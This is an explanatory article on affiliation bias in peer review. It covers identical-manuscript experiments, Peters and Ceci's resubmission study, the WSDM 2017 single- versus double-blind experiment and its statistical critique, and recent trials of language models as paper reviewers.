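# Affiliation Bias in Peer Review: Experiments with Identical Manuscripts on Human Reviewers and Language Models

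## What affiliation bias is and how identical manuscripts reveal it

In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers in the field to judge a manuscript before it decides whether to publish. Affiliation bias is the part of that judgement that comes from the institution named on the manuscript rather than the research in it. If a paper gets a better rating with a famous university's name on it than the identical paper would get with an obscure college's name, the difference is affiliation bias. It can arise whenever reviewers see the authors' affiliations, as in single-blind review, where reviewers know who the authors are but authors don't know who the reviewers are. Double-blind review hides each side from the other, although a reviewer can sometimes guess the authors or find the paper online.

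The Catalog of Bias entry *Affiliation bias* uses the term more widely, to include geographical, professional, political and commercial associations as well as institutional ones. *Bias in Peer Review of Forensic Psychiatry Publications* limits it to the prestige, or lack of prestige, of the author's institution, the narrower sense that most experiments address.

Reviewers may also respond to an author's prominence, country or personal ties. Author prominence is the fame of the person, which can differ from the prestige of the employer, as with a Nobel laureate at a small college. Country bias is a response to the nation rather than the institution. An experimenter who swaps a rich American university for an unranked one in a poor country changes both the country and the prestige, and cannot tell which affected the reviewers. Heesen (2017), in *When journal editors play favorites*, uses the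 term "connection bias" for an editor's greater readiness to accept papers from authors she knows. Editors tend to be central figures in their fields, so they probably know more people at leading institutions than elsewhere, and connection bias could easily look like a preference for those institutions in a journal's records.

### Why acceptance rates cannot settle the matter

Acceptance rates alone can't establish affiliation bias, because prestigious institutions may submit better papers, which a perfectly fair reviewer would accept more often. The Catalog of Bias points out that these institutions tend to have more money, better equipment, more training and wider networks of collaborators. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, makes its whole review record public, including rejected submissions. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) reports that in 2021 ICLR accepted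 55.7% of borderline papers with an author from a top-25 computer-science institution and 45.2% of those without one. That gap of more than ten percentage points could reflect bias, better papers or both.

One remedy is to compare only papers with equal review scores. Ibrahim and colleagues did this and still found a difference of between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points, depending on the part of the data. But the area chair, the senior reviewer who makes the final decision at ICLR, also reads the paper, the full reviews and the authors' reply, and may notice real merits that the scores don't reflect. If area chairs hold outsiders to a higher bar, outsiders' accepted papers should do better afterwards than insiders' accepted papers, and so should their rejected ones. The team ran 27 tests for this pattern, using citations, novelty and the venue where rejected papers eventually appeared, and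 found none that survived correction for multiple testing.

That result does not rule out affiliation bias among the area chairs. ICLR review is double-blind, but the difference was 3.4 points among papers whose authors had already posted a public preprint under their own names, and only 0.2 points among the rest. This pattern would appear if area chairs recognised the authors and were influenced by their institutions. It might also appear if strong groups post preprints mainly of their strongest work.

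Records that omit rejected papers are even weaker evidence. In *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, Frachtenberg and McConville (2022) studied 2,439 accepted papers from 56 computer-systems conferences to see whether well-known authors appear more often when reviewers can see names. The best-known coauthor of each paper had more earlier publications on average at single-blind conferences than at double-blind ones (272 versus 231), but fewer citations per publication (34 versus 46). Both differences were statistically significant.

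Holding the text fixed avoids these problems. In an identical-manuscript experiment, the researcher makes two versions of one manuscript that differ only in the attribution, and randomly assigns one to each reviewer. Both versions have the same merits and faults, so the researcher does not need to know how good the manuscript is. Randomisation spreads harsh and lenient reviewers evenly between the versions, apart from chance. The remaining difference between the reviews of the high-prestige and low-prestige versions, usually called the gap, is therefore an effect of the cue, which is the information the researcher varied.

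### Design choices

The logic is simple, but there are many ways to build such an experiment, and they do not all measure quite the same thing.

Researchers must first choose between an invented manuscript and a real one. No reviewer will have seen an invented manuscript before, and it can be written to be of borderline quality, where a small influence is most likely to change the verdict. But it may also be thin or odd in ways that real submissions are not. A real manuscript avoids that problem, but a reviewer may have seen it before. This risk is acute for language models (AI systems trained on very large amounts of text), because their training text may include the published paper with its true authors' names. The same trade-off applies to the institution. An invented university removes personal ties from the comparison, but it lacks prestige in an unusual way, because nobody has heard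 of it, and a suspicious reviewer might look it up.

A volunteer can rate a dozen abstracts in the time it takes to read one full paper, so an experimenter who uses abstracts can recruit thousands of raters. But editorial decisions are based on the full text, and there are reasons (set out below) to expect a larger gap when raters see only 200 words.

Experimenters must also decide how many versions each reviewer sees. Showing one person the same text twice under different names reveals the purpose of the experiment, so most designs give each reviewer either a single version or several different papers with the attributions shuffled among them. Single-version designs need many reviewers because reviewers disagree so much. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers'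 ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34. If the true gap between versions is a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual spread of reviewers' ratings of that paper), the standard formula gives about 390 reviewers per version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, which is more than most journals could supply.

The comparison can also take two forms. *Justice in Judgment (2025)*, a study of language models, sets stronger-ranked universities against weaker-ranked ones on the same papers. This gives the widest contrast, but it cannot show whether a gap of one point is a bonus for the strong university or a penalty for the weak one. The other form compares each attribution with a blind baseline, the rating of the same text with no author or institution shown. *Prestige over merit (2025)* describes an experiment of this sort, in which language models rated more than 1,000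 economics papers both with named authors and anonymously. The baseline separates bonus from penalty, but removing the author line changes more than prestige. The manuscript then looks like a submission to a double-blind journal, and reviewers may read it as one.

Finally, reviewers who know they are in a study may guess its purpose and take care to look fair, or they may read less closely because no author's career depends on their verdict. Reviewers who do not know behave more naturally, but the study deceives them and uses up their unpaid time. Aczel and colleagues note that even randomly assigning real papers to different review procedures can raise ethical concerns, and this is one reason good experiments on human reviewers are scarce.

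Language models remove several of these obstacles. A model keeps no memory of earlier sessions when it starts a fresh one, so an experimenter can submit the same paper thousands of times under different names without a reviewer growing suspicious or tired. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 anonymised conference papers, three times at each of several settings, for a total of 60 reviews per paper and more than 8,000 overall. A thousand reviews of one paper by one model measure that model's average response to the paper very precisely, but they don't show how the model would respond to other papers or how other models would respond.

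### Measures of effect

Experimenters report gaps in several units, and the choice of unit can make the same result look large or small. Suppose reviewers reject 10% of a set of papers when the author line names a famous university and 12% of the same papers when it names an unknown one. The gap is 2 percentage points. The relative increase is 20%, because 2 is a fifth of 10. The odds ratio is the odds of rejection for the unknown university (12 to 88, or 0.136) divided by the odds for the famous one (10 to 90, or 0.111), which comes to about 1.23. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

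All three figures are correct, but they change in different ways if we count acceptances instead of rejections. The gap is still 2 points, while the relative change shrinks from 20% to about 2%, since 88 is only a little below 90. The odds ratio simply becomes its reciprocal, 0.81, and statisticians like it for this stability. But readers also need the starting rate to work out how many decisions change. At a journal that rejects half its papers, an odds ratio of 1.23 would mean a rise in rejections from 50% to about 55%, which is five points instead of two.

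When reviewers give scores, the natural measure is the average difference in points. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores makes results from five-point and ten-point scales comparable. Some studies of language models report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one attribution gets the higher score. A win rate doesn't measure the size of the difference. If the version attributed to a famous university scores higher in 60 of 100 pairs, the win rate is 60% whether it leads by a hundredth of a point each time or by two points.

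### Prestige as evidence

A reviewer could argue that affiliation bias is not a mistake, because a paper's quality is hard to judge, the author's institution carries some information about how good the work is likely to be, and a sensible person uses all the information available. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes as using characteristics that a decision-maker can observe as a proxy for relevant ones that she cannot.

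The standard model goes back to a 1972 article by the economist Edmund Phelps on hiring, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, give its algebra. Translated to peer review, it runs as follows. The quality of papers from a given group of institutions varies around a group mean *m*, with variance *s*². The reviewer cannot see quality directly. What she gets from reading the paper is a reading *y*, equal to the true quality plus an error with mean zero and variance *t*². If quality and error both follow a normal distribution and are independent, her best estimate of the quality is

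estimate = *w* × *y* + (1 − *w*) × *m*, where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²).

The estimate falls between what she read and what she expected. If she reads without error, *t*² is zero, *w* is 1, and the group mean drops out. If her reading is almost pure noise, *w* is close to 0 and she relies almost entirely on the institution's reputation. If she receives two identical papers, one from each group, the reading *y* is the same for both, so her estimates differ only by (1 − *w*) times the difference between the group means.

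Suppose *s*² = *t*² = 1, so that *w* is one half, and the prestigious group has a mean of 0.5 and the other group a mean of 0. A paper that reads as a 1 gets an estimate of 0.75 with an affiliation from the prestigious group and 0.5 with one from the other group. The gap of 0.25 is half the real difference between the group means. An author from the other group would need a paper that reads as a 1.5 to get the same estimate of 0.75.

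The model predicts that the gap should shrink as reading becomes more accurate, which experiments can check. If the error variance falls to 0.25, *w* rises to 0.8 and the gap drops to 0.1. If it rises to 4, as it might for someone skimming an abstract, the gap grows to 0.4. Heesen applies the same kind of model to an editor's knowledge of individual authors and similarly finds that more accurate referee reports reduce the differences in acceptance. He adds that the value of such knowledge depends on the field. In a laboratory science the reader has to trust that the authors ran the experiment as they say, whereas in mathematics the proof is on the page and the author's identity ought to add nothing. By contrast, a reviewer who simply liked prestigious names and added a fixed bonus for them would show the same gap in any field, however closely she read.

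The size of a gap doesn't show whether the reviewer's belief about the groups is accurate. A gap of 0.25 could come from a reviewer who correctly believes the difference is 0.5 and gives their reading a weight of 0.5, or from a more careful reader who has an exaggerated belief in a difference of 1.25 and a reading weight of 0.8. Aigner and Cain set mistaken beliefs aside, arguing that competition tends to drive out employers who persistently misjudge workers. Reviewers probably don't face similar pressure, because they are mostly unpaid, they rarely learn what happened to the papers they rejected, and nobody tracks how accurate their judgments are.

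Even if the belief is accurate, many people would still call the outcome unfair, and they have a case. An author at a little-known college who has written an excellent paper gets a lower estimate because of what her colleagues usually write, and nothing in her own manuscript can fully make up for it. Heesen argues that even an editor who cares only about quality commits an injustice when knowledge of the author tips the decision, because some authors then receive less credibility than their work deserves and anonymous review could have prevented it. Heesen is more cautious about institutions, granting that affiliation is less clearly irrelevant than race or gender, but leans towards the same verdict. Writing about hiring in philosophy in *Prestige Bias*, De Cruz (2018) argues that prestige can stand in for quality only if it is a reliable indicator and people of equal merit have equal access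 to it. De Cruz thinks neither condition is met.

Levy, by contrast, argues in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* (2023) that a paper's quality depends partly on its context, and that readers can rationally consider who wrote it when judging how good it is. Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of review. Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues note in *Bias in peer review* (2013) that any charge of bias rests on an implicit ideal of how review should work. An accurate prior based on who wrote the paper helps if the aim is to make the best guess about its quality, but does harm if the aim is to give equal papers equal chances.

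Another objection is practical and does not depend on anyone's ideal. An editor who can see the affiliation needs an independent reading from the reviewer, and a reviewer who has already mixed in the institution's reputation does not supply one. In the example above, suppose the reviewer passes on her estimates of 0.75 and 0.5, and the editor mistakes them for raw readings and applies the same formula again. The editor's estimates are then 0.625 for the paper from the prestigious institution and 0.25 for the other. The gap has grown from 0.25 to 0.375, even though both people reasoned sensibly from the information they thought they had.

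Affiliation bias, as the experiments measure it, includes accurate expectations about the quality of an institution's work, exaggerated ones, and plain snobbery. An identical-manuscript experiment shows that the institution changed the judgement, but not whether it should have.

### Language models as reviewers

The question now extends to language models because they already take part in reviewing on a large scale, with and without permission. The largest official trial took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It gave no scores or recommendations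 and replaced no human reviewers. In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents called the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

Unofficial use is probably more widespread. At ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned a subset of reviewers and papers either to a total ban on language models or to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. The policy made almost no difference to scores or acceptances. But in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, against 91.5% of those who had permission, so the trial compared less use with more use rather than no use with some. The looser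 policy still forbade reviewers from handing their judgement to the model, for example by asking it for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, but 36.5% of the reviewers under it reported at least one forbidden use. Publishers draw similar lines. Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve the wording of their own reports but tells them not to share the manuscript with AI tools, as Panda explains in *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (2026).

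Opinions on how well models review papers have changed quickly. In the study that Verma describes, four of the six OpenAI models accepted nearly all of the 137 papers, which came from a conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. A model that accepts everything cannot show a gap in acceptances, so experiments on such models have to look at scores. Newer models have done far better at writing reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared 134 reviews that well-paid human experts wrote of 124 paper drafts with reviews of the same drafts by Claude Opus 4.8. A model from another company rated the AI reviews better on every criterion, and former journal editors who judged a sample also preferred them.

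Neither AAAI-26 nor King and Worthington tested for affiliation bias, because the manuscripts reached the model without authors' names. But both gave a model access to web search, AAAI-26 in the stage that judged a paper's significance and King and Worthington in one of their two conditions. A search for related work can turn up a preprint that lists the authors' names and affiliations. A reviewer at a single-blind journal who pastes in the whole manuscript, including the title page, gives the model this information directly.

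## Published psychology articles resubmitted from invented institutions

In the best-known experiment on affiliation bias, the psychologists Douglas Peters of the University of North Dakota and Stephen Ceci of Cornell University took articles that leading psychology journals had already published, replaced the authors and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted them to the same journals. The editors and referees did not know they were part of an experiment. Most of the journals did not recognise the articles, and those journals rejected all but one.

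The idea of resubmitting published articles came from a prank on the book trade. In 1979 the writer Chuck Ross typed out Jerzy Kosinski's prize-winning novel *Steps* and sent it, without a title, to fourteen publishers and thirteen literary agents. All of them rejected it, including its original publisher, according to Armstrong's *Is Review By Peers As Fair As It Appears?* (1982).

### Procedure and results

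Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, chose twelve widely read American psychology journals that rejected about 80% of submissions and let referees see who the authors were. From each journal they took one research article by authors at a prestigious and productive psychology department. They did not ask the journals for permission, but *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) notes that the original authors gave theirs.

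Peters and Ceci replaced the original names and institutions with fictitious ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". They also slightly changed the titles, abstracts and first few paragraphs to make the articles harder to recognise, and left everything else unchanged. *Is Peer Review Truly Unbiased?* (2013), an All About Work blog post on the full paper and the debate around it, describes these alterations. The journals received the manuscripts 18 to 32 months after the originals appeared.

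Three of the 38 editors and referees who handled the resubmitted articles noticed that the work was already in print, which stopped three of the articles. The other nine went through normal review, and 16 of the 18 referees recommended against publication. The editors rejected eight and accepted one. Each editor told Peters and Ceci that he had examined the manuscript himself and agreed with the referees.

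Many of the reports gave "serious methodological flaws" as the reason, and some complained about the writing. None objected that the findings were old, which would have been a perfectly good reason to reject them. (The authors' own summary for a magazine, Ceci and Peters (1982), in *Peer Review*, speaks of thirteen articles instead of twelve.)

### How many rejections luck would produce

The drop from twelve acceptances out of twelve to one out of nine cannot simply be credited to the changed names. Peters and Ceci picked these articles because journals had accepted them, so the first figure was bound to be twelve out of twelve. If acceptance depends heavily on chance, most of the articles could be rejected on a second submission even under their original names.

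The study had no control group of the same articles resubmitted under prestigious names, so we can only estimate what unbiased referees would probably have done.

Suppose that acceptance is pure luck and each article has the usual 80% chance of rejection. The expected number of rejections among nine articles is then 7.2. The chance of exactly eight is 9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2, or about 30%, and the chance of nine is 0.8⁹, or about 13%, so luck would produce eight or more rejections about 44% of the time. Armstrong (1982) made the same comparison with acceptance rates in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, one of the published commentaries on the study, noting that 11% does not differ significantly from the usual 20%. The experiment could not have shown that the articles were rejected more often than this baseline predicts, because even nine rejections out of nine could easily have happened by luck.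 At least fourteen articles, all rejected, would be needed to bring the probability below 5%.

The 80% baseline is too pessimistic for these articles because it covers everything the journals receive, including hopeless manuscripts, while these articles had already passed review once. If referees can tell good papers from bad at all, such articles should do better than average on a second attempt. How much better depends on how closely referees agree. Aczel and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.34, which is a starting point for estimating the difference.

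A rough model can convert that correlation into a rejection rate. It assumes that a journal accepts the fifth of its submissions with the highest average score from two referees, and that scores are normally distributed. Averages of two scores are more consistent than single scores, so the correlation between one pair's average and another pair's rises to 2 × 0.34 / (1 + 0.34), or about 0.51, by the standard formula. An article that made the top fifth once has about a 44% chance of making it again, so a journal with no bias would reject about 56% of its own published articles if they were resubmitted. The table gives the result for this correlation and for two lower ones.

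| Correlation between two referees | Published articles rejected on a second attempt, without bias | Expected rejections out of nine | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 7.2 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 5.9 | 12% |
| 0.34 | 56% | 5.0 | 4% |

So the case for bias depends on how well referees agreed with one another, which the study did not measure. If psychology referees around 1980 agreed about as well as the later average, luck is an unlikely but not absurd explanation of eight rejections. If they agreed much less, luck is enough to explain them. Some fields have come close to the top row. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) cites a study from 2000 in which clinical neuroscience reviewers agreed barely better than chance.

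The result seemed especially shocking because scientists expected much better of peer review. Armstrong described the experiment to 22 professors as a proposal and asked them to predict the outcome. Most were editors or associate editors of prestigious journals, and none had heard of the study. On average, they expected journals to detect 66% of the resubmitted articles and reject 42% of the rest. The actual figures were 25% and 89%. If the true rejection rate were 42%, journals would reject eight or more out of nine articles only about once in 200 tries. The professors' forecasts were for articles with the names changed, so they evidently thought that good work would usually be accepted again even from an unknown author.

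Armstrong pointed out that the two referees of each article agreed. Both referees of the accepted article were in favour, and all 16 referees of the other eight were against. This counts against pure luck, because if the two favourable verdicts had fallen at random among the 18 referees, two to an article, they would have landed on the same article only one time in 17. By contrast, *Beyond journals and peer review* (2013) describes a conference at which the two reviewers split on 29 of 58 papers, the rate expected from coin tosses. Peters and Ceci's referees seem to have been reacting to something that both of an article's reviewers could see. That could have been the author line, or a real weakness in the article that the original referees had missed or had forgiven because of who wrote it.

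Armstrong also suspected that the affiliation might explain the single acceptance. The article's invented author had an ordinary name, Wade Johnston, and Peters and Ceci told Armstrong that they had originally submitted it from the University of North Dakota, a real university where Peters worked. Armstrong asked nine colleagues at the Wharton School which of the study's six institutions was the most prestigious, and eight picked North Dakota. But another of the nine articles was also submitted from North Dakota, and the journal rejected it. A single acceptance placed at random would fall on one of those two articles two times in nine, so the pattern adds almost no evidence of affiliation bias.

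### What else the new names changed

Even if luck does not explain the results, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the institution. Peters and Ceci changed the author and the institution together, so referees might have been reacting to the lack of a familiar name rather than a familiar university. An invented author also has no earlier publications, which a specialist might find odd in someone submitting polished work to a leading journal. And the name "Center for Human Potential" suggests a place outside academic psychology rather than a low-ranked psychology department, so a referee's distrust of it may be weak evidence of how the same referee would treat a modest state college.

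A smaller concern is that Peters and Ceci disguised the articles by rewriting the parts a referee reads first. If their versions were clumsier than the originals, some of the complaints about the writing may have been fair.

### The commentary and the authors' reply

*Science* and the *American Psychologist* rejected Peters and Ceci's paper before *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it in June 1982, with more than fifty commentaries and a response from the authors. According to Armstrong, most commentators considered the study important despite its shortcomings. Armstrong agreed with Peters and Ceci that bias against unknown authors and institutions was the best explanation for the results, but asked for evidence that would distinguish it from chance.

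Some of the criticism was about whether the study could be trusted. Peters and Ceci had promised some of the journals confidentiality in return for information, so they could not disclose everything. Armstrong wanted to know which papers they had used, who the referees were and what the reports said, and asked how anyone could be sure that the study had taken place. Without the reports, outsiders could not check whether the "methodological flaws" were real.

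Daniel Perlman, another commentator, defended the referees with a pilot study suggesting that, within a given journal, papers from higher-status institutions are better. If so, any distrust of an unknown institute could have been statistical discrimination rather than snobbery. Such distrust would still have misled the referees here, because all nine articles had originally come from prestigious departments.

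Martin Starr, editor-in-chief of *Management Science*, replied to Armstrong's article that autumn with a rival explanation, that the editors had chosen their referees badly. He argued that a competent referee would have recognised a resubmitted article or at least known that its findings were not new. This explains why referees failed to spot the resubmissions better than it explains why they rejected them. A referee who doesn't know the literature should think an old result is newer than it is and, if anything, be more inclined to accept it.

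Many commentators objected on ethical grounds that Peters and Ceci had deceived editors who had never agreed to take part. The deception also led 18 referees to spend time writing reports. One argument for the deception is that an editor who knew disguised articles were coming would have looked for them. One editor found out and tried to sabotage the study by warning the others. Several editors were angry, and some withheld information that would have made the findings easier to interpret.

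In their response, Peters and Ceci conceded that the design had limits. They could, for example, have resubmitted articles by low-status authors under high-status names. But they maintained that the results still pointed to serious difficulties in peer review. This claim is safer than one of affiliation bias, because a journal that turns down most of its own published articles is sorting them poorly, whether the cause is the names or luck.

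Later authors have cited the study as evidence of both unreliable refereeing and prestige bias. *Beyond journals and peer review* uses it to illustrate how unreliable referees are and does not mention prestige. Walker, Barros and colleagues (2015), in *Personal attributes of authors and reviewers*, call it a quasi-experiment demonstrating that papers from high-prestige institutions have a significantly higher chance of acceptance. The study cannot demonstrate this, because Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the name of a high-prestige institution.

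### What a control group would have added

The simplest way to fix the design would be to give every article an invented author and randomly assign that author to either a leading department or an obscure institution. Luck, stale findings, poor referees and clumsy rewriting would then affect both groups alike, and the rejection rate in the prestigious group would measure how often journals reject articles they have already published when the author's affiliation is not a disadvantage.

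Peters and Ceci mentioned a reverse condition, resubmitting published articles by low-status authors under prestigious names. If those articles passed easily, luck could not be the reason. Armstrong suggested repeating the experiment at journals that hide authors' names from referees. A much lower rejection rate there would point to bias, while an unchanged rate would point to chance.

Any of these would have needed far more than twelve articles. An experimenter would need verdicts on about 80 articles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rejection rate from 60% to 80% at the 5% significance level. If journals recognised a quarter of the articles, as they did in 1982, each group would need more than a hundred submissions.

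Nobody seems to have repeated the study. A 2013 post on All About Work reported a search of journal databases that found no attempt. A commenter on the post described planning one and giving up, because journals could now find the original articles online and submitting them under the names of consenting colleagues would have broken university rules and journals' codes of ethics. The university's lawyer also advised against it.

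The most similar later experiment suggests that journals are less certain to detect a resubmitted article than the commenter feared. In *Stress testing journals*, Cobey, Rice and colleagues (2020) sent an article already published in *Nature* to 602 biomedical journals. An ethics board had approved the experiment, and the team explained it to every journal about a month later. Only 133 journals (22%) rejected the article within that month on ethical grounds such as plagiarism or duplicate publication. Nearly half had not replied, and many others said the topic was outside their scope, so few referees read it. Because every submission carried the lead investigator's real name, the experiment measures how well journals spot duplicates and does not test for affiliation bias.

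Later experiments on affiliation include a comparison condition, but their results disagree. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* found that reviewers favoured top universities when they could see who the authors were. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) found that the institution had no effect on psychologists' ratings of an abstract.

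## Conference papers read with and without author names

At WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, every submission went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not. In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) found that reviewers who could see this information were more likely to recommend papers from top universities, top companies and famous authors. WSDM switched to double-blind review the following year. The experiment is perhaps the best known of its kind in computer science, according to *The role of author identities in peer review*, but it has also drawn a serious statistical criticism.

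Unlike Peters and Ceci, who changed the names on their manuscripts, Tomkins and colleagues kept the real names and varied only which reviewers could see them. This gave them a blind baseline for every paper. But the papers with prestigious names came from prestigious institutions, and if those papers were also better, the analysis has to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the work.

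### Bidding, assignment and review

Tomkins and Zhang chaired the programme committee, and the organisers had asked them to consider double-blind review. They could have assigned some papers to single-blind review and others to double-blind review, as Blank's 1991 trial at the *American Economic Review* did. They explain in the preprint *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* that they decided against this because authors could reasonably complain that the kind of review they got had hurt their chances. They also decided not to lie to anyone involved, so they could not use invented authors.

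The experimenters split the committee at random into a single-blind and a double-blind group. Reviewers first bid on the submissions they wanted to read, and only the single-blind group could see who the authors were while bidding. The conference software then used the bids to assign two reviewers from each group to each paper. The manuscript files were anonymous for everyone, and single-blind reviewers found the names and affiliations in the reviewing software. The experiment ended after reviewers submitted their scores but before they discussed the papers, so it measures recommendations and not final decisions.

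Tomkins and colleagues report 974 double-blind and 983 single-blind reviewers, but these are almost certainly counts of reviews, because elsewhere they put each group at 121 people. Of the 500 papers, 453 received four reviews and 47 received three. That makes 1,953 reviews, close to the 1,957 obtained by adding the two reported figures. Each reviewer therefore read about eight papers.

### The model and its estimates

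To measure a paper's quality, Tomkins and colleagues averaged the two double-blind reviewers' scores, with a small adjustment for how each reviewer ranked the paper against the others they had read. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula for the odds of an outcome, to the single-blind reviewers' recommendations:

log odds of a vote to accept = −1.83 + 0.80 × quality + 0.46 × top university + 0.49 × famous author + 0.74 × top company + four smaller terms

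Quality is measured in standard deviations. Each of the other terms is 1 if the paper has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio, so 0.46 becomes 1.58. If names had no influence and the quality measure were perfect, the coefficients for prestige would differ from zero only by chance.

A paper counted as coming from a top university if at least one author was from one of the 50 universities ranked highest in computer science worldwide. The top companies were Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! and Facebook. A famous author had at least three earlier WSDM papers and at least 100 publications in a standard computer-science bibliography. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for a paper of average quality that has only the feature in question. A paper of average quality with none of the features has about a 14% chance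 of a favourable vote.

| Feature | Share of papers | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Chance of a vote to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top company | 18% | 2.10 (1.31 to 3.35) | 25% |
| Famous author | 16% | 1.63 (1.05 to 2.53) | 21% |
| Top university | 27% | 1.58 (1.09 to 2.29) | 20% |

A rise from 14% to 20% is a big advantage at a conference that accepted 15.6% of its submissions. But the intervals are wide, and the lower ends for universities and famous authors are close to 1. The regression tested seven features at once. If we divide the usual 5% threshold by seven to allow for this, only the result for companies (*p* = 0.002) passes, not those for universities (*p* = 0.012) or famous authors (*p* = 0.027).

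Fame and institution have separate terms, so the estimate for universities does not simply reflect the most famous people working at the best places. But only 57 authors counted as famous. A professor known to every reviewer who had published just twice at WSDM would count only towards the university effect.

Names also affected which papers reviewers chose to read. Single-blind reviewers bid for an average of 19.9 papers, a fifth fewer than the 24.9 for double-blind reviewers. (The published figure is 22%, which doesn't quite match these averages.) Single-blind reviewers' bids also favoured papers from top companies (odds ratio 1.17) and top universities (1.13). *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* (Tomkins and Heavlin, 2017) suggests that reviewers who don't see names become more engaged. An equally plausible explanation is that names help reviewers decide quickly what to skip.

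Several other comparisons found no clear effect of seeing names. Reviews were about the same length in both groups. Average scores did not differ significantly (−2.07 with names and −1.90 without, on a scale from −6 to 6), so there is no sign that seeing names made reviewers more generous overall. Papers from the United States, from academia or from the reviewer's own country had no detectable advantage. The odds ratio of 0.78 for papers with a female author was not statistically significant, nor were the results from three other ways of coding gender. After the experiment closed and all reviewers could see the names, those who had not seen them before did not revise their scores significantly more often than the others.

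### How noise can look like bias

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) showed in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that the WSDM analysis can find bias where there is none. Their main objection is that the regression treats the average of two reviewers' opinions as the paper's true quality, although that average is a noisy measure.

The algebra is the same as in the earlier example of statistical discrimination, where two papers that both read as a 1 got estimates of 0.75 and 0.5 because one came from a group with a higher average. Here the noisy blind score replaces the reading. If papers from top universities are better on average, then of two papers with the same high blind score, luck probably contributed less to the score of the one from a top university. Single-blind reviewers who ignore names and judge only the work will tend to prefer that paper, because it is probably better. The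 regression treats the two papers as equally good because their blind scores match, so it attributes the preference to the university.

This problem arises only if top universities submit better papers and the blind scores are noisy. If top universities did not submit better papers, the noise would not favour them, and if the blind scores were exact, the regression would correctly adjust for the difference in quality. Stelmakh and colleagues simulated conferences with both features and no bias. Under some conditions, a test that should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time did so in at least half the simulations. The simulated reviewers even agreed much better than the real ones, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two blind reviewers of a paper. Larger conferences make the problem worse, because extra papers shrink the margin of error around the estimate without moving it towards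 the truth.

This could explain part of the WSDM result. The two blind reviewers' quality scores correlated at 0.38, so by the formula used earlier for pairs of referees, about 55% of the variation in their average reflects something stable about the paper. A rough calculation from that figure suggests that noise alone would produce the whole university effect if blind reviewers scored top-university papers about 0.6 standard deviations above the rest. For companies, the difference would have to be about 0.9. Both differences are large, but a difference of 0.3 between top universities and everyone else is plausible. It would account for nearly half of the university effect and leave the remainder well short of statistical significance.

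Noise also weakens the measured link between blind scores and acceptance. Tomkins and colleagues say that a top university helps a paper as much as 0.57 standard deviations of quality, but their comparison uses this weakened link to measure the effect of quality, so the figure is probably too high even if the bias is real.

Stelmakh and colleagues raised two other problems with the test. The true relation between quality and votes may not follow the logistic formula, and in their simulations a different curve alone could create false alarms. The regression also treats one reviewer's eight or so reviews as if different people had written them.

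Their last two objections concern the experiment itself. Single-blind reviewers could see names when they bid, so the two groups may have had different kinds of reviewer for the same paper. For example, lenient reviewers who like to read famous authors could bid for those papers and get them when names were visible, but would get a more ordinary mix when names were hidden. Famous authors would then receive kinder reviews in the single-blind group even if no reviewer gave them credit for being famous. Hiding names during bidding would not entirely solve this, because software that matches papers to reviewers by topic can also produce groups that differ systematically.

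### A more cautious test

Stelmakh and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require estimating a paper's quality. It pairs each single-blind reviewer with a double-blind reviewer of the same paper and keeps only the pairs who disagree about accepting it. If names don't matter, the reviewer who saw them should be the one voting to accept in about half of these pairs, however good the paper is. Bias towards top universities would make that share higher for their papers than for others. The test counts each reviewer only once so that reviewers who are always harsh or always kind don't distort the result.

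This caution requires a large sample. With an odds ratio of 1.58, the single-blind reviewer would be the one who accepts in about 61% of disagreements over top-university papers, instead of 50%. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 300 disagreements in each group of papers. WSDM had 121 reviewers on each side, which allows at most 121 pairs, including pairs that agreed. Even without the rule that each reviewer counts once, the 135 top-university papers would give only about 270 pairs. The test would probably have missed the bias at WSDM even if it was real.

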